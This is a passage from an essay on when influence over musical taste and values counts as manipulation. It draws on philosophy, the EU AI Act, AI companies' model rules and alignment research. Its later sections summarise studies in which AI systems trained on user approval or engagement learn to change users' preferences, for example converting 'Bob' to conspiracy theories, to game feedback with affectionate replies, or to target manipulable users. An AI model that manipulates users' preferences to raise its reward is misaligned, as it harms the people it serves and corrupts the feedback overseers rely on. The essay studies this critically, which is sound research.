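| Plain repetition | Probably | Yes | Depends on why repetition works | Yes | Yes | Incentive, intent, some covertness |
| Jazz friend | No | No | No | No | No | Intent |
| Narrowing recommender | No | Arguably | No | Only if software can have aims | Yes | Incentive, covertness, perhaps harm |

Under all the definitions, the false counts are manipulation and the jazz friend's influence is not. A winter of records will probably change the listener's taste more than any advertisement would, and some of the change may come from mere exposure, as it does with the radio programmer. But she knows what her friend is trying to do, she can argue with him or ask him to stop, and he tells her what to listen for.

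The labelled advertisement is a hard case because a label shows who is trying to influence people but not how. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist whose advertisements go only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. They would call this manipulative even with a label, since viewers still wouldn't know why they were seeing the advertisement at that moment. An ordinary advertisement for an album doesn't have this problem. Klenk's verdict on it is harsher, because the company will normally choose whichever version sells best, whether or not it gives anyone a reason to buy the album.

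For the paid song, the disagreement is about whether a good outcome matters. The listener ends up with a song she loves, so there is nothing wrong with her preference. Susser and colleagues would object to the process, and they use the term "Trojan horse" for advertisements disguised as ordinary content. Noggle's definition also applies if the curator hides the payment so that she will think he chose the song on merit. Klenk's depends on whether the curator would have taken the money for a bad song too. If so, she was merely lucky that the song was good. Influencers told NPR that they accept payment only for songs they would probably recommend anyway. If that is true, they do better on Klenk's test than on the hidden-influence definition.

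The definitions differ most on plain repetition. Listeners can hear that a song keeps coming back, but they may not realise that this is why they have started to like it. Under Noggle's definition, whether this is manipulation depends on which of the two explanations of mere exposure is right. If listeners are mistaking familiarity for quality, the programmer is exploiting an error, but if they are only losing their wariness of a new song, they have made no mistake and he has helped them enjoy it. Sunstein's two versions also give different results, because daily airplay appeals very little to reflection but involves no trick.

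The programmer might reply that every playlist repeats something, so he may as well repeat the songs he wants people to like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", which are small changes to how people encounter their options, meant to influence what they choose. It gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Similarly, an assistant has to put some song first, but that doesn't justify every reason for choosing which one.

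Some philosophers see disagreements like these as a reason to give up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it matters more to identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether it is objectionable. Her approach works well for the paid song, because people can agree that the curator shouldn't have hidden the payment even if they disagree about whether he manipulated anyone.

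### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The narrowing recommender falls outside several of the definitions only because nobody intended it to narrow anything. But even among people, manipulation may require little intention. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to.

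One way to extend this to software is to look at the company, which aimed to keep people listening and never checked how this affected their tastes. That resembles the recklessness Baron describes, at least if the company had some reason to expect the effect. Holtz and colleagues reported in 2020 that personalised recommendations had narrowed individuals' podcast listening on Spotify, and since then a streaming service could hardly call such narrowing unforeseeable. If its own analysts find the narrowing and the company leaves the system unchanged, the claim that nobody intended the effect becomes much weaker.

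The other way is to look for something in the system that could stand in for an intention. Carroll and colleagues describe several proposals and add that intent in this sense implies nothing about whether a system has a mind and doesn't excuse its designers. Under the most basic definition Henry Ashton derived from criminal law, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

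The narrowing recommender meets most of these conditions. It could have picked other songs, it can roughly track the listener's changing taste from her play history, and it gets more reward from narrowing her taste if people with narrow tastes listen longer. Foresight is harder to establish. Software that predicts only whether she will play the next song doesn't meet this condition, because it has no representation of her taste next year. Software trained on rewards over many months might have learned that certain songs make people easier to please later, but engineers may be unable to tell, because what it has learned is spread across millions of numbers that are hard to interpret.

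A test of behaviour avoids some of that difficulty. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Kenton and others that defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Engineers could apply this idea by training a recommender in two simulations, one where people whose tastes narrow listen for longer and one where they get bored and leave. If the recommender narrows tastes only in the first, it does so because longer listening is rewarded. If it narrows them equally in both, the effect is probably a by-product of something else, such as a tendency to recommend songs similar to the last one.

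This test seems the most useful substitute for intention because researchers can run it without reading the system's internal workings, although the result depends on how realistic the simulated listeners are. It would also separate systematic influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trying random actions will occasionally do something covert and harmful that also raises its reward, and that calling this manipulation seems too strict. But there is no agreed threshold for how much adaptation should count. What looks like planning may also come from a process outside the software. A company that repeatedly retrains a simple recommender and keeps whichever version earns the most could end up with one that shifts tastes profitably, even though neither the software nor any employee planned it.

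### The European Union's ban

European lawmakers had to deal with the same question in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. This one has three main elements, and an AI system must meet all of them:

- Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
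- Distortion: the objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- Harm: that decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but "or the effect" seems to make it unnecessary. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper on the draft law, suggested interpreting "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness, with intent meaning the same kind of planning that Carroll and colleagues describe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* support this reading. In one of their examples, a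 general-purpose chatbot may use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, and the provider is expected to build in safeguards before releasing it. A company therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying that its chatbot had picked up the techniques in training.

The technique element is fairly broad. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary, the guidelines describe subliminal techniques as those that can influence people without their being aware of the influence, how it works, or its effects. Taken literally, this could include simple repetition, since listeners seldom know how it works on them. False counts are clearly deceptive, and hiding a payment may be deceptive too.

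Distortion is harder to establish for taste. The article concerns decisions, and a liking that grows over a year of Fridays isn't obviously a decision. The paid song raises another problem, because a listener who would have chosen it anyway has not made a different decision.

None of the six cases comes close to causing significant harm. The guidelines give an online music platform as an example of a system outside the ban. It infers users' emotions and recommends songs to suit their moods, while avoiding too many depressing ones, which the Commission thinks is unlikely to cause significant harm. The same techniques could well fall under the ban if the potential harm were greater. For example, a financial assistant that invented popularity figures to sell people a ruinous investment would be deceiving them into a decision that costs them their savings. For songs, the EU's rules on paid ranking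 and unfair commercial practices are much more likely to apply.

### What AI companies tell their assistants

AI companies also set rules for how their own models treat users, and a model can break these rules without causing significant harm. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by emphasising some viewpoints and omitting others. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models may choose the assistant's tone and topics, but may not instruct it to manipulate users or work against their interests. The second rule matters more for paid songs, because the agenda would belong to a label or streaming service, not to the assistant.

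Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it asks its assistant, Claude, not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The rule about weaknesses resembles Susser and colleagues' definition, and the rule about emotions is close to Noggle's norm that a feeling should suit the situation. As a further test, Anthropic says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

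Here is how the law and the two sets of rules would apply if an AI assistant, or software it relied on, did what happens in each case:

| Case | Article 5(1)(a) | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unlabelled paid song | Not covered, too little harm | Probably forbidden, as concealment | Probably forbidden, by the disclosure test |
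| False counts | Not covered, too little harm | Forbidden, as dishonest | Forbidden, as dishonest |
| Plain repetition | Not covered, too little harm | Forbidden only if it serves an agenda | Suspect only if Claude would not want to give the reason |
| Jazz friend | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Narrowing recommender | Not covered, too little harm | Not covered | Covered only if Claude itself picks songs to keep her listening |

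The disclosure test works well on the paid song, because the curator doesn't want to say "I suggested this because a label paid for it." The test also handles repetition more sensibly than most of the definitions do. An assistant could easily tell a listener that it keeps returning to one difficult album because she asked for help getting into free jazz and such music takes several hearings. It could much less easily tell her that the album's label wanted her to get used to it.

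The test depends on what the influencer would be willing to admit, not on how alert the listener is, so it avoids Klenk's complaint about the car buyer. But like the hidden-influence definition, it wrongly passes the man offering drinks to his rival, because he makes no secret of his aim. The test also relies on the influencer's conscience. An assistant that had learned in training to treat sales as a service to the customer might willingly disclose tactics that the customer would resent. It would be stricter to ask whether the customer would object once she understood the influence, though her answer might depend on the taste she had acquired.

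Neither company's rules deal well with the narrowing recommender. Anthropic tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance, which would matter if Claude were choosing the songs. But an assistant often passes on songs that a separate recommender has selected, and it can be honest about everything it knows without knowing that the selection is getting narrower.

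## When an acquired taste counts as a person's own

A person may judge an influence by the very taste it gave her. This problem predates recommender systems. Economists argued about it in the 1950s and 1960s in relation to advertising, and philosophers later took it up as a question about autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes autonomy as governing oneself, guided by desires and considerations that are not simply imposed from outside. That description is hard to apply to musical taste, since nearly all of it comes from outside in some way.

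### Wants that producers create

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, attacked the usual case for producing ever more consumer goods. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The case for more production is that people urgently want the goods.
2. A want can support that case only if it doesn't come from the production that satisfies it.
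3. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively through advertising.
4. So satisfying those wants cannot justify the production.

Galbraith defends the second premise with an example. If demons filled a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, it would be kind to find him the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and feeding them only made them more demanding, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith therefore allows that a want with a silly or even immoral origin can still deserve satisfaction, and he objects only when whatever satisfies the want also created it.

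Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961):

1. Apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly all their wants from the society around them.
2. Nobody would want novels or symphonies if nobody had ever produced any.
3. Some of these wants are among the most important that people have.
4. So a want is not unimportant just because production gave rise to it.

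Hayek adds that his own taste for Jane Austen and Trollope did not originate with him, and that schools deliberately try to give children such tastes.

The reply refutes the claim that created wants are worthless. It also exposes a weakness in the story about the demons, because creating a taste and then satisfying it can leave a person better off. Someone who satisfies a craving may only return to where he was before it began, but a reader who learns to love Austen gains a new pleasure.

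Galbraith still has a good point about evidence, and it also weakens Coase's defence of payola. If listeners like a song because a label paid stations to keep playing it, their liking doesn't show that it was the right song to play.

Hayek also argued that no producer can "determine" what people want, because each producer competes with the rest and consumers learn from one another. He thought that even someone exposed to only one producer would soon feel the stronger influence of other people's example. He conceded that if producers could determine wants, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity". His defence therefore depends partly on how many independent influences reach a person. A listener who gets nearly all her music from one assistant has fewer such influences than one with a radio, a record shop and opinionated friends. If the assistant tailors its recommendations to her,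 her friends may never have heard the same songs.

### Learning to listen

Not all free-market economists shared Hayek's confidence. In 1934, Frank Knight of the University of Chicago complained that markets tend to "produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants" (quoted in Steedman 2011, *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*). But two later Chicago economists, Stigler and Becker, went further than Hayek. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) treats people's underlying preferences as fixed, even when they see advertising or spend years listening to music.

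They start from Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In their model, what people ultimately want is not records but "music appreciation", *M*, which they produce for themselves out of listening time, *t*, and acquired skill, *S*:

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

Here *j* is the period and *E* stands for education. Listening now builds skill that makes each later hour of listening more rewarding. The person's preference for music appreciation over other things stays fixed, but gaining the same amount of music appreciation takes less time.

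Suppose an hour of folk gives the listener two units of enjoyment, while an hour of electronic music gives her one at first and three after a year's practice. A unit of enjoyment from electronic music used to take her 60 minutes and now takes 20, against 30 for folk, so she switches to electronic music. On this model, she has become better at listening to electronic music, although most people would say that her taste had changed.

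Stigler and Becker also describe the reverse, harmful addiction, in which consuming something now makes it harder to enjoy later. Their example is heroin. A listener who can no longer sit through a quiet song may be a milder case.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as something like a price cut. If an advertisement makes people think that a piece of jewellery confers more prestige, they believe they are getting more prestige for their money, so they buy more. Stigler and Becker say that this works whether people believe it "correctly or incorrectly". That may be enough for predicting sales, but judging whether the advertiser treated people fairly requires knowing whether the belief was correct.

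An article published by the Mises Institute objects that the two economists rule out changes of taste by definition. The economists admit that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. It is useful here because it shows how the listener could have a complaint even if her tastes never changed. If a year of jazz would have brought her to four units an hour, whoever steered her towards electronic music for money has left her with the less rewarding skill. The model is less convincing for values, because someone who stops caring whether musicians earn a living has not become more skilled at anything.

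### Arrington and Crisp on advertising

The philosopher Robert Arrington accepted Hayek's point and tried to explain what makes a desire a person's own. In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982) he imagines seeing a television commercial for a hair dye and suddenly wanting to be young again. Arrington holds that this desire is his own if he accepts it, even though the commercial caused it. His desire for a steak sauce whose commercial he has seen too often is not his own, because he disowns it. Arrington thinks people accept most of the desires that advertising gives them, and his main evidence is that they keep buying the same products without regret.

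He also denies that advertisers usually control anyone. To control a person, he says, they would have to intend her to act in a certain way, cause her to do it, and intend to supply every condition needed for it. Most advertisements instead rely on desires people already have, such as a desire for youth or adventure. But Arrington concedes in a footnote that if advertisers deliberately mould people's basic tastes, they control their customers to that extent. His defence covers a label that uses a listener's existing love of dancing to sell her a single, but it may not cover one that pays for a year of recommendations to give her a lasting taste for its genre.

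Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, replied that people would not accept these desires if they knew where they came from. Most people, he argues, have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. An actor manipulates an audience with unconscious body language, but the audience has a good reason to accept it. A cinema that flashes subliminal advertisements for ice cream gives its customers no such reason. (Both philosophers use this example, from a report about a cinema in New Jersey. The market researcher behind the report, James Vicary, later admitted that he had too little data to show anything, but it still works as a thought experiment.)

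Crisp is right that repeat purchases prove little. If an advertisement has given someone a desire she can't trace, she will keep buying the product whether or not she would approve of how the desire arose. The same is true of a listener who plays a song two hundred times.

Crisp's next step is weaker. He says that the cinema's customers, once told, would probably still want ice cream but would no longer accept the desire. But they could just as well resent the cinema and be happy to want ice cream. He adds that if some people claim not to mind being manipulated, this may be a sign of profound manipulation. That could be true of some of them. But if both minding and not minding count as evidence of manipulation, nothing a consumer says could count against it.

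Crisp has a better idea in his account of how education differs from brainwashing. A student, unlike a victim of brainwashing, can accept the full story of how she came by her beliefs and still hold them.

### Three tests of ownership

If a listener comes to love electronic music because a label secretly paid to have it recommended to her, is the taste her own?

Arrington's idea of acceptance comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to Sider's summary in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, the second-order desires that matter most are a person's desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt calls someone who has none of these a "wanton".

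The listener passes this test if she is glad to be moved by her love of electronic music. The payment makes no difference, because the test depends only on how her present attitudes fit together. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, writing in 2002 about moral responsibility that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, it doesn't matter how he came to be that way. Yet a passage from the 1971 paper, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, suggests some unease. Frankfurt writes there that a person may feel he lacks free will when he realises that the match between his desires is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". That could well describe the listener when she learns about the payment.

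John Christman made history part of the test, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, regards as a crucial advance. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A desire is autonomous if:

- the person did not resist its development when paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention;
- her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
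- her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead whether the person would disavow the result if she knew how it came about. He imagines a revolutionary whose devotion to the cause comes entirely from a kidnapping and torture she has forgotten. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. But people can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave them. Crisp's argument about the ice cream didn't distinguish between disapproving of an influence and disavowing its result.

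The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the listener's taste. If she had learned in March that a label was paying, she might have told the assistant to stop, in which case her taste fails the 1991 test. If she learns in December, she might be furious with the company but still love the music, in which case it passes the later test. The later version seems right about whose taste it is, but only the 1991 version accounts for the company denying her a chance to refuse. A taste can be a person's own even if someone wronged her in giving it to her.

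Christman doesn't require the listener to endorse her taste wholeheartedly, as long as she doesn't feel alienated from it, that is, doesn't want to reject and resist it. If she does feel alienated, she must be able to change. He also takes seriously the objection that reflection can mislead, and illustrates it with Thomas Hardy's Jude, whose strict upbringing persuades him that his love for his cousin is only friendly concern. Similarly, a listener brought up to believe that real music needs acoustic instruments might disown her new taste out of snobbery.

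Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) focuses on the options a person had. The title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning that the fox has unconsciously stopped wanting what he can't have, which spares him frustration. This differs from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible. An adaptive preference also tends to reverse when the lost option returns, whereas a preference formed by trying both options is more likely to last.

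The listener had more choice than the fox, since she could have searched for folk at any time. But the assistant stopped offering it, and her new indifference may be an adjustment to what was on the list. One way to test this is to put folk back on her Friday list for a few months. If she soon enjoys it again, the indifference was probably adaptive. If she doesn't, she may have learned something about what she likes or just formed a habit. Elster's test applies less to her love of electronic music, because the assistant supplied plenty of it.

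### When the influence also produces the approval

Frankfurt and Christman both leave the verdict to the person whose taste has changed. This invites a serious objection:

1. A person judges a new taste by her own standards, including her views about what is worth hearing and what counts as fair treatment.
2. She acquired those standards from other people too.
3. An influence strong enough to change her taste may therefore be strong enough to change her standards.
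4. If it changes both, she will approve of the taste because of the same influence that gave it to her.
5. So her approval doesn't show that the influence was acceptable.

Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't help, since the influence may have reached that judgement as well.

The objection makes approval weaker evidence that a change in taste was fair. Suppose that 90 per cent of people approve of changes in their taste that came about fairly, and 30 per cent approve of changes that came about through manipulation. Someone's approval then triples the odds that her change was fair. If manipulators become so good that 90 per cent of their victims approve too, her approval doesn't change the odds. Even then, it isn't evidence of manipulation, though Crisp's remark about people who don't mind might suggest that it is.

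This is Galbraith's argument again, applied to approval instead of wants. A company can't justify its influence by citing satisfaction that the influence produced. But Hayek's reply also applies. A teacher who gets a class to love late Beethoven also teaches the pupils what to listen for, so their gratitude depends on standards she gave them. If that made a taste inauthentic, hardly any educated taste would be authentic.

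Christman discounts a person's judgement of her own taste if it results from factors that guarantee a particular outcome, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that left little room for questions. This deals with the extreme cases and stops the regress, because the test no longer requires her to approve of her own approval. But it would miss an influence that made approval very likely without guaranteeing it. Somebody also has to decide which influences distort reflection, and can't settle that just by asking the person whose reflection may be distorted.

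It would help to ask her whether she would mind worse versions of the story, in which the label had paid for songs she disliked, or the service had faked the play counts or ignored her when she asked for folk. If she approves of every version, we learn very little from her approval of the real one, but if she objects to some and not others, her judgement is probably still working.

The objection is also weaker for music than it first appears. Coming to love synthesisers gives a listener no reason to think better of bribery, so she can acquire the taste and keep her views on honest dealing. The worry is greater when the source of the songs also talks to her about them, because it can tell her every Friday that it doesn't matter who paid.

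### The earlier self and the later self

An obvious remedy is to ask what she would have said before the influence began, but her earlier self lacked experience of what she later came to like. Her parents and the radio had already shaped that earlier self, though this particular influence had not.

The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this lack in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone who has never eaten durian can't learn from a description what it tastes like. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, also change what a person cares about. In one of Paul's examples, a person is offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand. The person can't imagine a vampire's life well enough to judge it, and the friends may like it because becoming vampires changed their preferences. On Paul's account, neither the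 old preferences nor the new ones automatically have authority, although a person may reasonably choose such an experience in order to discover what it is like and who she will become.

Electronic music is closer to durian than to vampirism, since a three-minute song is a decent sample. But a beginner doesn't hear what a practised listener hears, as Stigler and Becker's model implies. If someone who hasn't yet acquired the taste says she would hate to become a person who likes electronic music, she is judging it without the skill that makes it enjoyable.

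Agnes Callard gives a further reason in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her main examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about it, and may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. Callard calls her reason for taking the class "proleptic", meaning that she acts in anticipation of a value she only partly grasps. It would make no sense to reject the change because of her present taste, since she enrolled to improve that taste.

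Callard's student knows that she is trying to change, and does much of the work herself. The listener in the hidden-payment case had asked for new music, so she was willing to be surprised, but she didn't know that anyone was trying to give her a new taste. Aspiration explains how a new taste can be a person's own achievement, but tastes that people merely drift into may still be theirs.

Since each self has something the other lacks, it is tempting to consult both. There are four possible results:

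| | Later self accepts the taste | Later self rejects the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self would have agreed to the change | A friend announces that he will turn her into a jazz lover, and succeeds | She asks for music to help her work, and now can't work in silence |
| Earlier self would have refused | She thought opera absurd until a friend took her, or a label secretly paid for her new taste | A label secretly paid for a taste that she now wants to be rid of |

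The hard cases are at the bottom left. Requiring both the earlier and the later self to agree would rule out the opera lover's case along with the hidden payment, while requiring only the later self's agreement would allow both.

It works better to ask the earlier and later selves different questions. The earlier self can't say what it is like to love electronic music, but she can still say whether a label should be allowed to choose her songs in secret. The later self can say whether the music is worth hearing. On this approach, the opera lover has no complaint if her friend was open about what he was doing. The listener whose songs were chosen through hidden payments does have a complaint about how she acquired her taste, even though it is her own.

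Experience can also change people's minds about methods, so their earlier view of those methods can't be final either. Someone who dreads hearing a difficult album ten times may decide afterwards that this was the only way she could have come to appreciate it. But she can then explain what the repetition allowed her to hear. It is hard to see how she could give a comparable explanation for keeping the payment secret.

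### Why values are harder

Dividing the questions this way works for music because musical taste is largely separate from views about fair treatment. Suppose instead that the listener begins the year believing that musicians should earn a living from their work. Over many friendly conversations, the assistant persuades her that their pay is no concern of hers. She then learns that the service has been favouring songs with low royalties, and doesn't mind. The influence has removed the conviction that would have led her to object. She would now dismiss her earlier self's charge of callousness as sentimental, and she has no third set of values with which to settle the disagreement.

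Values also depend on reasons in a way that tastes don't. Nobody has to justify liking a drum machine, but someone who changes her mind about musicians' pay thinks her new view is better than the old one, and she could be wrong. This makes a mistake more serious, but it also allows a check that isn't possible for tastes, because she can set out the facts and arguments that persuaded her and people who haven't had the same conversations can examine them. If she changed her mind because the assistant told her that streaming makes most musicians rich, her new view rests on a falsehood, however sincerely she approves of it. Crisp's comparison of the student with the victim of brainwashing fits this case much better than it fits ice cream. The check is less decisive when people agree on all the facts but still disagree about what matters.

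Other people also have a stake in a person's values, especially her political ones. Christman is interested in autonomy because liberal states claim legitimacy on the grounds that autonomous citizens can endorse their institutions. A government that shaped its citizens' values until they endorsed it would only appear to meet that requirement.

It would be dangerous to conclude that someone else should decide which of a person's values are really hers. Hayek accused Galbraith of using doubts about consumers' wants to justify forcing people to spend their money on purposes Galbraith preferred. Christman accepts that most people know themselves less well than theories of autonomy assume. He still thinks political institutions should treat them as the representatives of their own values, and ask them to reflect on those values and give their reasons.

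## Measuring how far an AI system has moved a preference

Engineers train an AI system by choosing a score and adjusting the system until it scores highly. If the score is based on users' satisfaction, and the system can change what satisfies them, a user's earlier and later selves may disagree about how well the system did. The engineers then have to decide whether to score it by the user's earlier preferences or the later ones.

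*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it scored higher by soothing her worries than by urging her to eat better. Alice ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and approves of the help she got, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

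Suppose a music recommender's folk fans skip half the songs they get, while fans of one style of electronic music will play almost anything in it. If the system is scored on how much people listen over the next year, it can raise its score by turning folk fans into fans of that electronic style. It can learn to do this without an engineer programming it, because the data include patterns in how people's tastes change in response to songs, and training rewards any use of those patterns that increases listening.

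### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The standard mathematical model for this kind of training is the Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed rule called the reward function gives the step a score. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP:

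$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, *A* the set of actions, and Θ the set of the person's possible states of mind. *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of mind, given the current ones and the action. *R* with the subscript θ is the score the person would give a step when in state of mind θ. A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them. A person in one state of mind can also score steps that happen while he is in another, and the scores he would give in the two states may conflict.

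In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. Bob's scores depend on which he is at the time:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

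Suppose the system's total is the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gets −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(*H* − 1) − 100. Over two steps that is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100 compared with 30, and over ten it is 800 compared with 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore does best by converting him.

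Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then a system that adds up these scores does best by causing the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Even if Bob's scores are right, the argument that he gains more than he loses, and that the system should therefore go ahead, assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the conspiracy theorist he becomes. Philosophers and economists dispute this. Letting the original Bob raise his objection until it outweighed the later gains wouldn't help, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response.

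The same table of scores also describes a much more welcome kind of influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. Once she has exercised, she is glad she did and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would want Bob left alone. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the scores can treat them differently.

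Having the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it isn't a general solution. Clickbait scores well at first but later erodes users' trust in the service. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

### Eight ways to keep score

The sum of Bob's scores as he goes along is the "real-time" objective. Two obvious alternatives use the judgement of the person at the start or at the end:

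$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(t)$$

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(t)$$

$$U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

Here *R*(*t*) is the score for step *t*, and the subscript shows whether that score comes from the person's state of mind at that step, at the start or at the end.

Recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement come closest to the real-time objective. The final objective resembles the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate replies after reading them. The final objective is even worse for Bob than the real-time one. After one step, a converted Bob would rate his conversion +100, while an unconverted Bob would rate being left alone only +10, so converting him scores higher immediately.

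The initial objective leaves Bob alone if he starts with his original views. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and pull him back if he changes his mind. This objective can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that optimizes for that ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then hates the life and scores every step of it at −10.

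Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob, starting with his original views | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converted, if the system plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Converted at once | Ignores everyone he was before |
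| Initial | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person he would have become if the system had done nothing | Left alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system must leave his development unchanged | Left alone | Rules out helping people change for the better |
| Myopic | The person at this step, ignoring all later ones | Left alone | Chooses clickbait |
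| Privileged | One version of him, picked in advance | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version he could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their very simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail in a real product.

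Some evidence suggests that systems trained on users' approval learn shortcuts to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than a version with none. Its tone became noticeably more "positive and bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When taken too far, this training produced models that kept ending their replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

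*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which used simulated users, suggests that training may produce manipulation aimed at users whose feedback a chatbot can game, even if they are a very small share of all users. Neither experiment shows that real people's preferences changed. Meta's users may have tapped the heart more often because an affectionate goodbye invites it. To find out whether a system has changed the people who use it, researchers have to measure those people's preferences and compare them with a baseline.

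### Comparing with a baseline

The usual method is to compare a person's preferences with a baseline, the course they would have taken without the influence in question. Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone if her preferences are likely to develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This definition includes side effects, so it covers the listening-time case, in which an assistant shifted a listener's taste without anyone intending it.

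Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had designed a way to check a recommender before releasing it:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose.
2. Train a neural network to predict each next choice by first estimating the person's current preferences. In doing so, it learns how preferences change.
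3. Use the network to simulate how people would respond to the new recommender, and where their preferences would go.
4. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers are willing to trust.

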